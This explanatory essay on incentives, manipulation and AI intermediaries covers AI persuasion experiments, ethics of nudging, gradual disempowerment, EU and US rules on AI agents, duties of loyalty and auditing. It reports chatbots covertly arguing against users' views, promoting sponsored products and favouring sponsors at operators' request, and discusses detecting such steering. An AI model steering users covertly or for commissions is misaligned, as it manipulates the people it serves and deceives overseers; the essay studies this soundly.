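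The second objection is weaker than it sounds, since a station could easily be responsible for a tenth of the participants and still add little to a prediction based on many other factors. Errors in measuring who listened would also usually hide a real effect, unless listening habits varied misleadingly with the terrain. Still, the 10% figure is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. It also can't show what the same broadcasts would have done in peacetime. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) makes this point in discussing political scientist Scott Straus's view that the messages mattered only amid wider violence.

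Besides spreading hatred, RTLM's broadcasts made clear that the government would not punish people who killed Tutsis or took their property. A listener whose opinion of Tutsis stayed the same could still have learned that he could now loot without punishment. This kind of propaganda works through incentives, by telling people what they can gain and get away with. Adena and colleagues considered the same explanation for Germany, but it can't account for the towns where radio reduced hostility, so at least part of the effect there came from persuasion.

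### Censorship by inconvenience

Incentives can also determine which messages people receive. The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues in the 2018 book *Censored* that much Chinese censorship works through friction. The authorities punish some people for what they write, but mostly make unwelcome information slow or awkward to reach. A determined reader can get round a blocked website with special software, but most people don't bother.

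Suppose a foreign news article is worth 0.5 units more to a mildly curious person than whatever else they might read. In the choice model, they open it 62% of the time. If the site is blocked and getting around the block takes 2 units of effort, that falls to 18%. If the article convinces one in ten of the unconvinced people who read it, the block reduces the number of people convinced from about 6 in 100 to about 2. Nobody has to rebut the article or threaten its readers, and some people may think the site is just slow.

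Removing the friction does not always undo its effects. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet, and few used it to read foreign news. When the researchers also offered small rewards for a few months to encourage visits to foreign news sites, many students kept reading them after the rewards ended. Their beliefs about politics and the economy changed too. The students had apparently not known how much they would value foreign news, so the censors benefited from low demand as well as from the block.

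### AI against professional persuaders

Chatbots can argue about politics, not only about books and investment funds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared several leading AI models with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Relative to a chat about an unrelated topic, AI shifted their ratings by roughly 13 points, elite debaters (including four world champions) by 8.3, and professional canvassers by 6.9.

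The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Practising against the AI that had beaten them brought them to 9.7 points, an improvement that could have been due to chance. But the AI did no better than the coached debaters when it was slowed to writing about 50 words at a time and taking a minute and a half to reply.

Speed seems to have mattered because it let the AI make more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when it was slowed down. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people moved than the number of accurate claims, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were wrong. Kamenica and Gentzkow's limit assumes a speaker who can't misreport the evidence, so it gives these listeners little protection.

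AI also got people to act. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while talking to AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The small bonus limited what anyone could raise. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23 in pay alone, whereas an AI can hold thousands of such conversations at once for far less.

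### A chatbot that argued in passing

The people in those experiments had agreed to a conversation lasting a median of 14 minutes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use instead. The researchers built an assistant, which 3,160 Americans used for ordinary tasks. For one randomly chosen group, it spent eight weeks arguing against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

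This moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could be due to chance. The effect on a broader three-question index was barely statistically significant. A single open conversation in which a chatbot tried to change the user's mind moved support by 21 points.

The assistant had few openings to bring up basic income, which explains part of the difference. It mentioned the topic in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation topics to the app to create more openings. But people who did see the argument still changed their views far less than those in the open conversation, probably because a passing remark, typically about 54 words in all, is a weak argument.

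The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after 5 to 10 months, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, about 3 would remain. That is a rough guess, since the countries and issues were different, but it would make the gap between open and covert persuasion much smaller.

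An operator could try to make up for weak persuasion by repeating it for years. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up, though they covered only eight weeks. The operator could also pay people to have the open conversation, much as researchers do. It would then use an incentive to gain an audience and a message to change minds.

### Cost, visibility and what remains

In a made-up example, 30 of 100 people already do what an operator wants. Paying $1 to everyone who does it raises the number to 60 and costs $60, or $2 for each person who changes, and the operator has to pay again next time. A message sent to all 100 people at 10 cents each, with a persuasion rate of 10%, changes 7 of the other 70, at about $1.40 each. Those seven may stay convinced for a while without further spending, but sending the message again is unlikely to bring the total to 60.

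People usually notice a payment, because it can only tempt them if they know about it, but they may not notice friction or a default. Covert persuasion is harder to hide from outsiders, since it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors could regularly send a chatbot the same questions and look for changes in its answers. Users who had the arguing assistant also rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it, although they used it just as much during the study.

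Behaviour can change back as soon as payments stop, as it did among electric-car drivers in Calgary, because people never changed their minds. The effects of persuasion tend to fade more gradually, and they fade more for some actions than for others. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give.

A temporary effect can have permanent consequences if it comes at the right moment. A vote counts even if the voter regrets it a month later. In Germany, the Nazis and their allies used the March 1933 election result to pass a law that let Hitler's government rule without parliament, and by summer they had outlawed every other party.

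### When paid action changes beliefs

Incentives sometimes change people's beliefs as well as their behaviour, although the contrast with propaganda assumes they don't. The students in Chen and Yang's study began reading foreign news partly for the rewards, then kept reading and changed their views. Some X users whom researchers paid to switch to the algorithmic feed also changed their opinions. In both cases, the payment led people to see different content, and that content persuaded them.

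Acting against one's own opinion may also change it without any new information. In a 1959 experiment by the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, students did a dull task and then earned either $1 or $20 for telling the next person that it was enjoyable. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to lie, while people who had lied for $1 justified it by deciding that the task hadn't been so bad. If this holds more widely, an operator that pays as little as possible is more likely to change people's minds than a generous one.

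Payment can also make people less willing to do what it rewards. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a trial in which offering about $7 for giving blood cut the share of women who agreed from 51% to 30%, but didn't change men's decisions. The share of women didn't fall when they could pass the money on to charity, which suggests that being paid had made giving blood less appealing to them.

Whether an incentive changes people's beliefs probably depends more on the kind of action it rewards than on how often they repeat it. Charging a car at a different hour, as the Calgary drivers did night after night, teaches the driver little and implies no opinion. Paying people to read a newspaper, attend rallies or praise a policy in public is much more likely to change what they believe.

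## When is steering by incentives wrong?

Most people would object to some kinds of steering and accept others. They might disagree about automatic retirement saving, streak bonuses for drivers, chatbots that promote sponsored books, and feeds that rank posts by the reactions they are likely to get. Philosophers have proposed several tests for such cases, but the tests don't always give the same result.

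### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by thinking about why they acted. Persuasion offers reasons and coercion removes options, but both are usually open, so people can take them into account. Lying is one form of manipulation, but true statements can also manipulate people by playing on fear or the urge to follow a crowd.

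By this definition, putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is plausibly manipulative, while a nutrition label isn't, because it helps people think. The canteen may still be right to move the fruit, since Susser and colleagues hold only that manipulation always does some harm, which a benefit can outweigh. The harm is that people act for reasons they haven't recognised or endorsed, even when the manipulator is kind and the result is good.

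The streak bonus is open, because it works only if drivers know about it. Automatic saving relies on inertia, but the employer announces it and uses inertia to counteract procrastination. The sponsored chatbot fails the test, because readers can't easily tell that its flat descriptions of the other books are deliberate. The feed is harder to judge, because users know that software orders their posts but not how, and the software may learn to exploit anger without any engineer intending it. If the operator notices this and carries on, the exploitation is arguably intentional.

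In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) deny that manipulation always undermines autonomy. They imagine an app that helps its users question social conventions. One user, Cordula, drops several old friends, trains for a triathlon and endorses these changes on reflection, yet the app seems to have too much power over her. The example suggests that influence can be excessive even when it is open and welcome. It doesn't quite refute Susser and colleagues, because the app seems to do openly what Cordula wanted and so hasn't manipulated her by their definition.

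### Purpose and character

Economists usually treat an incentive as a trade, which seems fair if both sides agree freely. The political scientist Ruth Grant treats incentives as a form of power, like coercion and persuasion. *Ethics and Incentives* (Grant, 2006) proposes three standards for judging an incentive: its purpose, whether people can freely refuse it, and its effect on the character of those involved. Her 2011 book *Strings Attached* develops these standards.

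An incentive can be wrong even when everyone involved freely agrees to it. In CFA Institute's *Untangling the Ethics of Incentives* (2012), Ruth Grant gives the example of plea bargaining, which benefits both the prosecutor and the defendant. But either an innocent person pleads guilty or a guilty one gets less punishment than they deserve, which defeats the purpose of a criminal court. In Russell Sage Foundation's *An Interview with Ruth Grant*, she adds that having choices isn't enough, since mice in a maze have them too. People tend to feel insulted when an incentive replaces persuasion, micromanages them or pays for something they would have done out of generosity.

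The streak bonus does worse by these standards than by the test of hidden influence. Shorter waits for passengers are a legitimate aim, and drivers can refuse trips, but the all-or-nothing payment discourages them from judging for themselves which trips are worth taking. The troubling incentive in the chatbot case is the one the sponsor offers the operator. Grant warns against rewards that lead people to neglect their duties to clients, as happened in the mortgage industry. A feed that rewards outrage may affect the character of the people who post.

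Grant is also wary of opt-outs. She questions whether an employer should donate part of an employee's salary to charity unless the employee objects, and she dislikes a college's practice of adding a political donation to tuition bills. Automatic saving is easier to defend because the money still belongs to the employee.

### Approval on reflection

*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2016) calls an influence manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Sunstein objects to manipulation partly because the resulting choices may benefit the manipulator instead of the person choosing. Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* holds that a nudge should make people better off by their own judgement. These ideas suggest asking whether a person who understood the steering and had time to think would approve of it.

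Staying in a retirement plan is weak evidence of approval, because inertia keeps people there. Many employees who aren't automatically enrolled soon start saving anyway, which is stronger evidence, though most of those offered automatic contribution increases didn't accept them. Most readers who had kept a sponsored book still kept it after learning of the sponsorship. Twitter users, however, didn't prefer the political tweets that the platform's ranking selected for them.

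A driver may welcome a streak bonus in the morning and regret it at midnight, and it isn't obvious which judgement should count. Long use makes this harder to decide, since someone may approve of a feed only because it has changed their tastes.

### Unchecked power

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave has to stay in the master's favour. Pettit calls this domination, meaning that someone can interfere in another person's choices at will, without any effective check. Interference isn't domination if the person controls it, as when someone asks a friend to keep the key to the drinks cabinet and can get it back the next day.

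By this test, even a generous streak bonus is worrying if drivers depend on the app and its operator can withdraw the bonus overnight. The owner of a social network can change every user's feed without their consent. An employer has less power over an employee's savings, because the employee can opt out and pension law limits what the employer can do with the money. A reader can easily close a chatbot that recommends books. But Kapoor and colleagues expect people to find it much harder to leave an assistant that has spent years learning about them, because a new one would serve them less well.

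| Case | Hidden and exploitative? | Bad purpose or effect on character? | Would people object on reflection? | Unchecked power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic saving | Mostly no | Mostly no | Mostly no | Limited |
| Streak bonus | No | Partly | Depends when they judge it | Yes, if drivers depend on the app |
| Sponsored chatbot | Yes | Yes | Mostly no, when the books are equally good | Little, unless leaving is costly |
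| Engagement-ranked feed | Partly | Partly | Often, for political posts | Yes |

The tests disagree most about the chatbot and the streak bonus. Most readers stood by their choice of books, but the chatbot had still hidden how it influenced them. Drivers know the terms of the bonus but have no say over them. The test of hidden influence seems best for judging a particular message or offer, and Pettit's for judging an operator's overall position. Approval on reflection is a weak test by itself when the operator has had years to shape what people approve of.

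### Hypernudges

Personalised software can adjust its influence every time the user responds. *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2016) compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a turn and, if the driver ignores it, calculates a new route from the car's position and the traffic. Yeung uses the term "hypernudge" for a nudge that software personalises and continuously updates in this way. The operator can reuse the data it collects, and one change to its algorithm can affect millions of people at once.

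*Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge* (Mills, 2022) argues that a hypernudge is a system of ordinary nudges, not a new type of nudge. Personalisation alone isn't new, since a short computer script can send students different reminders depending on how far they have got with a financial-aid application. The important difference is that a user who ignores one suggestion from a hypernudge gets another, whereas a speed hump has no further effect on a driver who speeds over it.

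If a user has a 10% chance of giving in to any one prompt, about 88% of users (1 − 0.9^20) will have given in at least once after 20 prompts. The true figure would probably be lower, because people who have refused several times are likely to be harder to persuade. Still, repeated prompts can stop being nudges, because a nudge has to be easy to avoid, and people can escape some of these systems only by giving up a useful service.

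Yeung doubts that consent can make hypernudges legitimate. By one estimate, reading every privacy policy a person encounters online would take 244 hours a year, and agreeing to share data isn't the same as agreeing to be deceived. Giving users some control over the algorithm may not help much either. Mills points out that if users can adjust five of a feed's 100 variables, the operator still decides which five.

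Yeung also describes hypernudges as extraordinarily powerful, but the evidence doesn't yet show this, since researchers have yet to isolate the effect of personalisation.

### The case for steering

Defenders of steering point out that every list has to put something first. A pension form can enrol people unless they object, leave them out unless they ask, or make them choose before they continue. Sunstein concludes from this that nudges are inevitable. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that an arrangement can be unavoidable without anyone having designed it. Many old cities, for example, grew without a planner. Also, different ways of presenting a choice often produce much the same result.

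That reply works better for customs than for software, because somebody decides how a ranking works. A ranking has to put something first, but that doesn't mean the top place should go to whoever pays most for it.

People sometimes ask for help with self-control, for example by having an assistant plan their week around a fitness goal. Refusing would hardly respect their autonomy. But a request for help with exercise doesn't give the operator permission to favour a gym that pays it a commission, and the user should be able to stop the help at any time. Koralus doubts that people would buy an assistant that confronted them with gruesome warnings about sugary drinks. Someone trying to give up sugary drinks might, but they would have chosen to receive the warnings.

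Another defence is that a well-meaning operator that refuses to steer leaves people to less scrupulous ones. In Meta's trial, people with a chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. This is a real drawback, and it can justify making a good option as convenient as a bad one, but not hidden persuasion, because almost any operator could claim its rivals are worse.

### Small effects on many people

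An effect that hardly matters to one person can be large across a population. Suppose an assistant with a billion users steers each of them once a month towards a product that costs $5 more than an equally good one. If this changes 1.4% of purchases, the average user loses 7 cents a month, which few would notice, but all users together lose $70 million a month. Kapoor and colleagues describe today's targeted advertising similarly, as usually harmless to the individual but effective at the margin across huge numbers of people.

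A single operator can push everyone the same way, whereas a million shopkeepers push their customers in different directions, so their effects partly cancel out. Yeung discusses the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's idea of "digital gerrymandering", in which a social network uses its feed to influence an election. Zittrain is sure that this would be wrong but struggles to explain why. Tests that examine one choice at a time may miss the problem, because each voter might see only true posts and be happy with them. Pettit's test explains it better, because the company would have power over a whole electorate without being accountable to it.

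Personalisation can make it harder for people to object together. In Koralus's example, one person sees a warning label and another doesn't, so they have no shared experience to discuss. He also worries that widespread steering stops people from learning to adapt. Workers with traditional pensions had little reason to plan for retirement, which became a problem when the pension system changed. Automatic enrolment helps them now but may leave them equally unprepared for the next change. This is plausible, but Koralus doesn't measure the effect.

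### Gradual disempowerment

People can push back against governments and companies partly because these institutions need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this need even if no AI system seizes power and nobody plans it.

Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though not automatically. People influence these systems deliberately by voting, protesting and choosing what to buy, and also just because the systems need them. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and workers spend much of that money on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate.

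If AI does most of this work, firms and governments have less reason to give people what they want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so can be less responsive to their citizens. Competition speeds up the change, because companies and countries that keep people in charge may fall behind those that don't. In the extreme case, people permanently lose the ability to secure even basic necessities.

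One institution might be able to correct another. For example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes.

The argument also applies to incentives. A ride-hailing company offers a streak bonus because it needs drivers. Once driverless cars can make the trips, it has no reason to offer drivers any bonus, fair or unfair.

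Competition offers users some protection, because a company that treats them badly may lose them to a rival. But this works only while users have money or attention that the rival wants. Switching assistants is also much easier than leaving an economy in which nobody needs one's work.

A political response may be the more important safeguard. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 for rules on AI. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ between countries, and the European Union's worker protections may soften the shock there.

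These examples only partly support the objection. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had little lasting direct effect, and a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people will have the most power to resist before the damage is obvious.

However, political influence doesn't depend entirely on work. Retired people earn no wages, but politicians court their votes. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government gains another source of income. Norway still needs its people's labour, though, so it is only a partial test.

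Steering might also weaken the political response. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give states more influence over culture and more power to prevent unrest. Covert persuasion currently seems a poor tool for this, since the chatbot that argued in passing did little to change people's views. Friction may be a more serious concern. Chinese censors make foreign news awkward to read, and software that manages people's feeds and calendars could make a protest just as awkward to find or attend.

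## What could keep an intermediary on its user's side?

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if the person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

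Most commercial steering doesn't meet the harm condition. The books that chatbots promoted were probably as good as the others, and choosing the wrong fund cost investors only pennies. A ban is more likely to apply to a chatbot that recommends payday loans to someone in financial distress, because a separate part of Article 5 prohibits exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The Act also counts harm to groups, but it isn't clear that a $5 loss for each of several million users would qualify.

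Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has no such harm condition, forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. But it doesn't apply to other businesses or to practices that consumer or data-protection law already covers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains.

The same Act requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The experiment on X suggests that opting out helps less the longer people wait, because those who switched the algorithm off still followed the accounts they had found through it.

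### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposal for a *Digital Fairness Act*, dated 11 November 2026, would close some of these gaps. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the Act entered into force.

The proposal would extend the ban on manipulative design to every business with an online interface. It would also blacklist ten designs, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A regulator could act against these without proving that they were unfair in the particular case, and the Commission could add new designs to the list. In some cross-border cases, the Commission could itself impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

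The rules on addictive features are weaker. They cover autoplay, endless scrolling and engagement streaks, but mostly just require companies to let users turn them off. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Among people who told the Commission they wanted action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in. Evidence on defaults supports an opt-in, since people often leave a setting unchanged even when changing it takes only a few taps.

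The proposal covers feeds even when nobody buys anything because, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, it treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Peters (2026), writing for the technology industry's trade association CCIA, argues in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* that the proposal duplicates existing law. The rules do overlap, and Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for a digital-rights group and welcomes the blacklist, also wants the proposal's relationship with the Digital Services Act clarified.

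Article 26 covers software agents that make contracts for consumers. On first use, a person would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some (such as those above a certain price) or none. But if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a purchase, or has any conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation every time. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (William Fry, Legal 500, 2026) explains that an agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy things on its own, while one funded by commissions would have to ask for confirmation of each purchase.

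That inconvenience may do more good than the disclosure, because it gives operators a reason to avoid commissions. Labels made little difference when chatbots promoted books, and most people accept a default, so someone who sees only the sponsored kettle on a confirmation screen will probably approve it. Showing the best unsponsored kettle beside it would let them compare the two. Article 26 leaves out financial services, and it is unclear what counts as a conflict of interest when a shop's own assistant proposes the shop's goods.

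### Personal prices

The proposal would restrict a personalised price only if the price is reasonably likely to cause harm and the seller knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Sellers wouldn't have to collect data to find out. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. However, the proposal only counts circumstances grave enough to impair the person's judgement. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that exhaustion or loneliness can be enough to change how people respond to commercial pressure.

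New York instead passed a law in 2025 that requires many businesses to tell customers when they set prices using an algorithm and the customer's personal data. Customers can't tell from the notice whether other people pay less, so they still have to shop around.

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5, and Kapoor and colleagues considered one highly unlikely. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. This power would probably cover an assistant that falsely claimed to be impartial, but a deliberately dull description of a rival's product is much harder to call deceptive.

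### A duty of loyalty

A human agent, such as a broker, must do more than avoid deceiving the client. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes the duty of loyalty in American common law. Agents may not take a personal benefit from a deal they make for a client, help the other side, compete with the client, or use the client's confidential information for themselves or anyone else. They must also make a reasonable effort to pass on facts the client would want to know.

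Such a duty would cover steering that involves no false statement. The assistant that asked about comfort and battery life, so that the shopper never mentioned sound, would probably breach it. Clients would also not have to write instructions that anticipate every trick.

Kolt describes several proposals for keeping AI agents loyal to their users. One would require an agent to disclose conflicts of interest, and another would forbid it from revealing information against the user's interests. A bolder proposal would presume an agent disloyal until it has explained how its actions served the user. This seems promising, because the operator has the records of those actions and the user usually doesn't.

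A duty to disclose what an agent knows is hard to apply, though, when researchers can't reliably establish what an AI model "knows". Common law also lets clients consent to a conflict of interest. If clicking to accept a long list of terms counted as consent, operators could escape the duty as easily as they now get permission to collect data.

A duty of loyalty wouldn't cure every bias either. ChatGPT and Gemini led shoppers towards expensive brands without any instruction to do so.

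### Why carrots and sticks fit AI agents badly

An employer can keep a salesperson loyal with a share of the profits or the threat of dismissal. Kolt argues that these methods are poorly suited to AI agents, because an agent's goals are set by its designers and need not include money. Designers could give an agent its own financial interest, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent.

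Many failures also come from incompetence, which rewards can't fix. For example, GPT-4.1 bought the more expensive of two otherwise identical products.

The argument applies to the software but much less to its operator, which is usually a company that cares a great deal about money, so fines can still work if they fall on the operator. Suppose steering earns a company $50 million a year and a regulator has a 5% chance of discovering it. By the expected-penalty formula, only a fine above $1 billion would deter a company that weighs only the expected fine against those earnings. If the chance of discovery rose to 50%, a fine slightly above $100 million would be enough.

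### What AI companies promise

Some companies have set their own limits on advertising. When OpenAI announced adverts for ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to label them, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence the answers. Anthropic announced the following month that its assistant Claude would carry no adverts, and no product placements that users hadn't asked for.

Keeping adverts apart from answers could prevent most of the effect seen in the book experiment, because it came from the chatbot's arguments rather than the position of the sponsored books. But OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT doesn't bind a travel company that builds its own assistant on an OpenAI model. In the flight test, such models often favoured sponsors when the operator suggested it.

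Companies can also change their policies. Outsiders could check OpenAI's promise by asking the same questions from accounts with and without adverts, using the same model, and comparing how often the answers recommend advertisers. This wouldn't detect favouritism that affected both kinds of account equally.

### Agents that belong to the user

Kapoor and colleagues would rather remove the operator's conflict of interest. Their "agent advocate" would run on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud, and work only for the user. It could combine several social networks into one feed arranged as the user wished, leave out adverts and block tracking. In a sale, the buyer and seller would each have their own agent instead of sharing an intermediary that profits from both.

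Such agents need capable models that no platform can withdraw. Kapoor and colleagues therefore favour open-weight models, but many come from the same large companies. Meta or Google could use licence terms to forbid agents that draw revenue away from their platforms, and Chinese developers have to follow their government's rules. Kapoor and colleagues want democracies to fund public models and affordable computing power to run them. They also want competition regulators to stop platforms from blocking outside agents, and they want rules that let users take their data to a new provider.

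Cost is a serious obstacle. Suppose a loyal agent costs $10 a month, while a free one makes its user overpay by $5 on a third of purchases. The loyal agent pays for itself only if the user buys at least six things a month through it. Even then, many users would choose the free one because they can't see what it costs them. The loyal agent has one financial advantage, because the user who pays for extra reasoning also benefits from the better choice.

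Security is another problem. An agent that reads its user's email and pays bills is worth attacking, and a large platform can probably afford better protection than a small start-up. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials that record what an agent can do and who is accountable for it, and clearinghouses that check transactions for fraud, collusion and manipulation. They don't expect clearinghouses to become platforms themselves, because each would do only one job. There is some reason to doubt this, because a few networks dominate card payments, which they use as a model.

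User control doesn't guarantee good choices either. Kapoor and colleagues accept that making an AI agent reliably loyal is far from solved. If many small companies built their advocates on one open model, a seller who found a phrase that swayed the model could steer them all. Any of those companies might also later start taking commissions. Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents lie on a spectrum, and that moving them closer to the user's side is worthwhile even if none gets all the way there.

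### Getting into the shop

An AI agent can't compare shops that block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon's site, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* Amazon argued that this was unauthorised access under federal and Californian computer-crime laws. *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Shopping Agent* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) recounts that a district court found Amazon likely to win and barred the assistant from the site in March 2026.

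On 4 August the federal appeals court for the western states lifted the ban. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that when a user sends the agent to Amazon, it is the user, not Perplexity, who accesses Amazon's computers. No appeals court had decided this question before, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the ruling rests on the facts presented. The case has gone back to the lower court. The decision concerns computer-access laws, so it doesn't oblige Amazon to make its pages work for outside agents.

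One approach is to let people choose their own agent. US Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*. The draft would require large platforms to admit authorised outside agents "on the same terms as a user" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The threshold would be 50 million monthly American users, and the Federal Trade Commission would keep a register of approved agents, according to CXM (2026). However, an outside agent can also take commissions.

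Agents visit pages designed to sell things. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, Busch (2026) points out that EU law protects people from manipulative design but does not give their agents equivalent protection. The Digital Fairness Act's general ban also refers to manipulating consumers, so it may not cover a page that misleads only software. Busch suggests building consumer rights into the technical standards that agents and shops use to trade.

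A shop could send an agent prices, delivery times and return terms as plain data. That wouldn't remove every bias, because the models Allouah and colleagues tested still favoured certain positions in a plain text list. The agent could choose several times, shuffling the list each time, and keep the product it picked most often, though this would cost more.

### What an auditor needs to see

Enforcing these rules depends on somebody noticing the steering. Kolt warns that people can't adequately supervise agents that act at such speed and scale, and that even a single business decision can be hard to judge. An auditor can start by examining the operator's instructions to the model, its ranking weights and its payments from sellers. These would reveal a request to favour certain airlines, but may reveal nothing if the system learned from sales data that pushing one product is profitable, because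 nobody wrote that aim down.

Logs can help with such cases if they include what the user didn't see. An auditor needs the options the software rejected, the order in which it listed the rest, the prices it showed, and the questions it asked or left out. Users can sometimes assemble part of this record themselves, as Uber drivers did by pooling their data.

A randomised test can show whether payment changes the advice. The operator attaches a commission to one of several equally good products, chosen at random, and the auditor compares how often the assistant recommends a product with and without the commission. Smaller effects take more conversations to detect. The table assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

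| Effect of the commission on how often people choose a product | Conversations needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 26.8% to 61.2%, as with the persuasive book chatbot | about 30 |
| From 20% to 25% | about 1,100 |
| From 17.3% to 18.7%, as with an average nudge-unit trial | about 11,800 |

Researchers could use simulated shoppers to catch a chatbot that pushes a product hard. Slight steering is much harder to detect, yet it can be worth millions to an operator with enough users. One test for it is to assign commissions to real products at random and see whether the chatbot recommends those products more often. Only the operator can assign the commissions, so regulators would have to require the test and check how the operator ran it.

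The operator might also behave better while auditors are watching, as Volkswagen did when it fitted diesel cars with software that fully controlled emissions only during official tests. Sampling ordinary conversations, with users' permission, would make this harder. To assess repeated rewards, auditors would also need a record of how people behave without steering.

### Which remedy reaches which kind of steering

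| What the operator does | Remedy that could reach it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes a product for a commission | Duty of loyalty, with confirmation of each paid suggestion | People may approve without comparing |
| Leaves options out or ranks them low | A user-controlled agent with access to rival shops | Cost, and the agent's own biases |
| Makes refusing or cancelling difficult | Blacklist of deceptive designs | The EU's new list is only a proposal |
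| Keeps people scrolling | Addictive features off by default | The Commission proposes an off switch instead |
| Sets personal prices | Disclosure, or a ban where it harms vulnerable people | Customers can't see what others pay |
| Persuades covertly or asks selective questions | Duty of loyalty, checked by randomised tests | Small effects need thousands of conversations |
| Designs shop pages that sway AI agents | Plain data formats and shuffled lists | Legal protection for agents is unclear |
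| Changes workers' pay or bonuses without explanation | Access to pooled pay records | Workers find out only afterwards |
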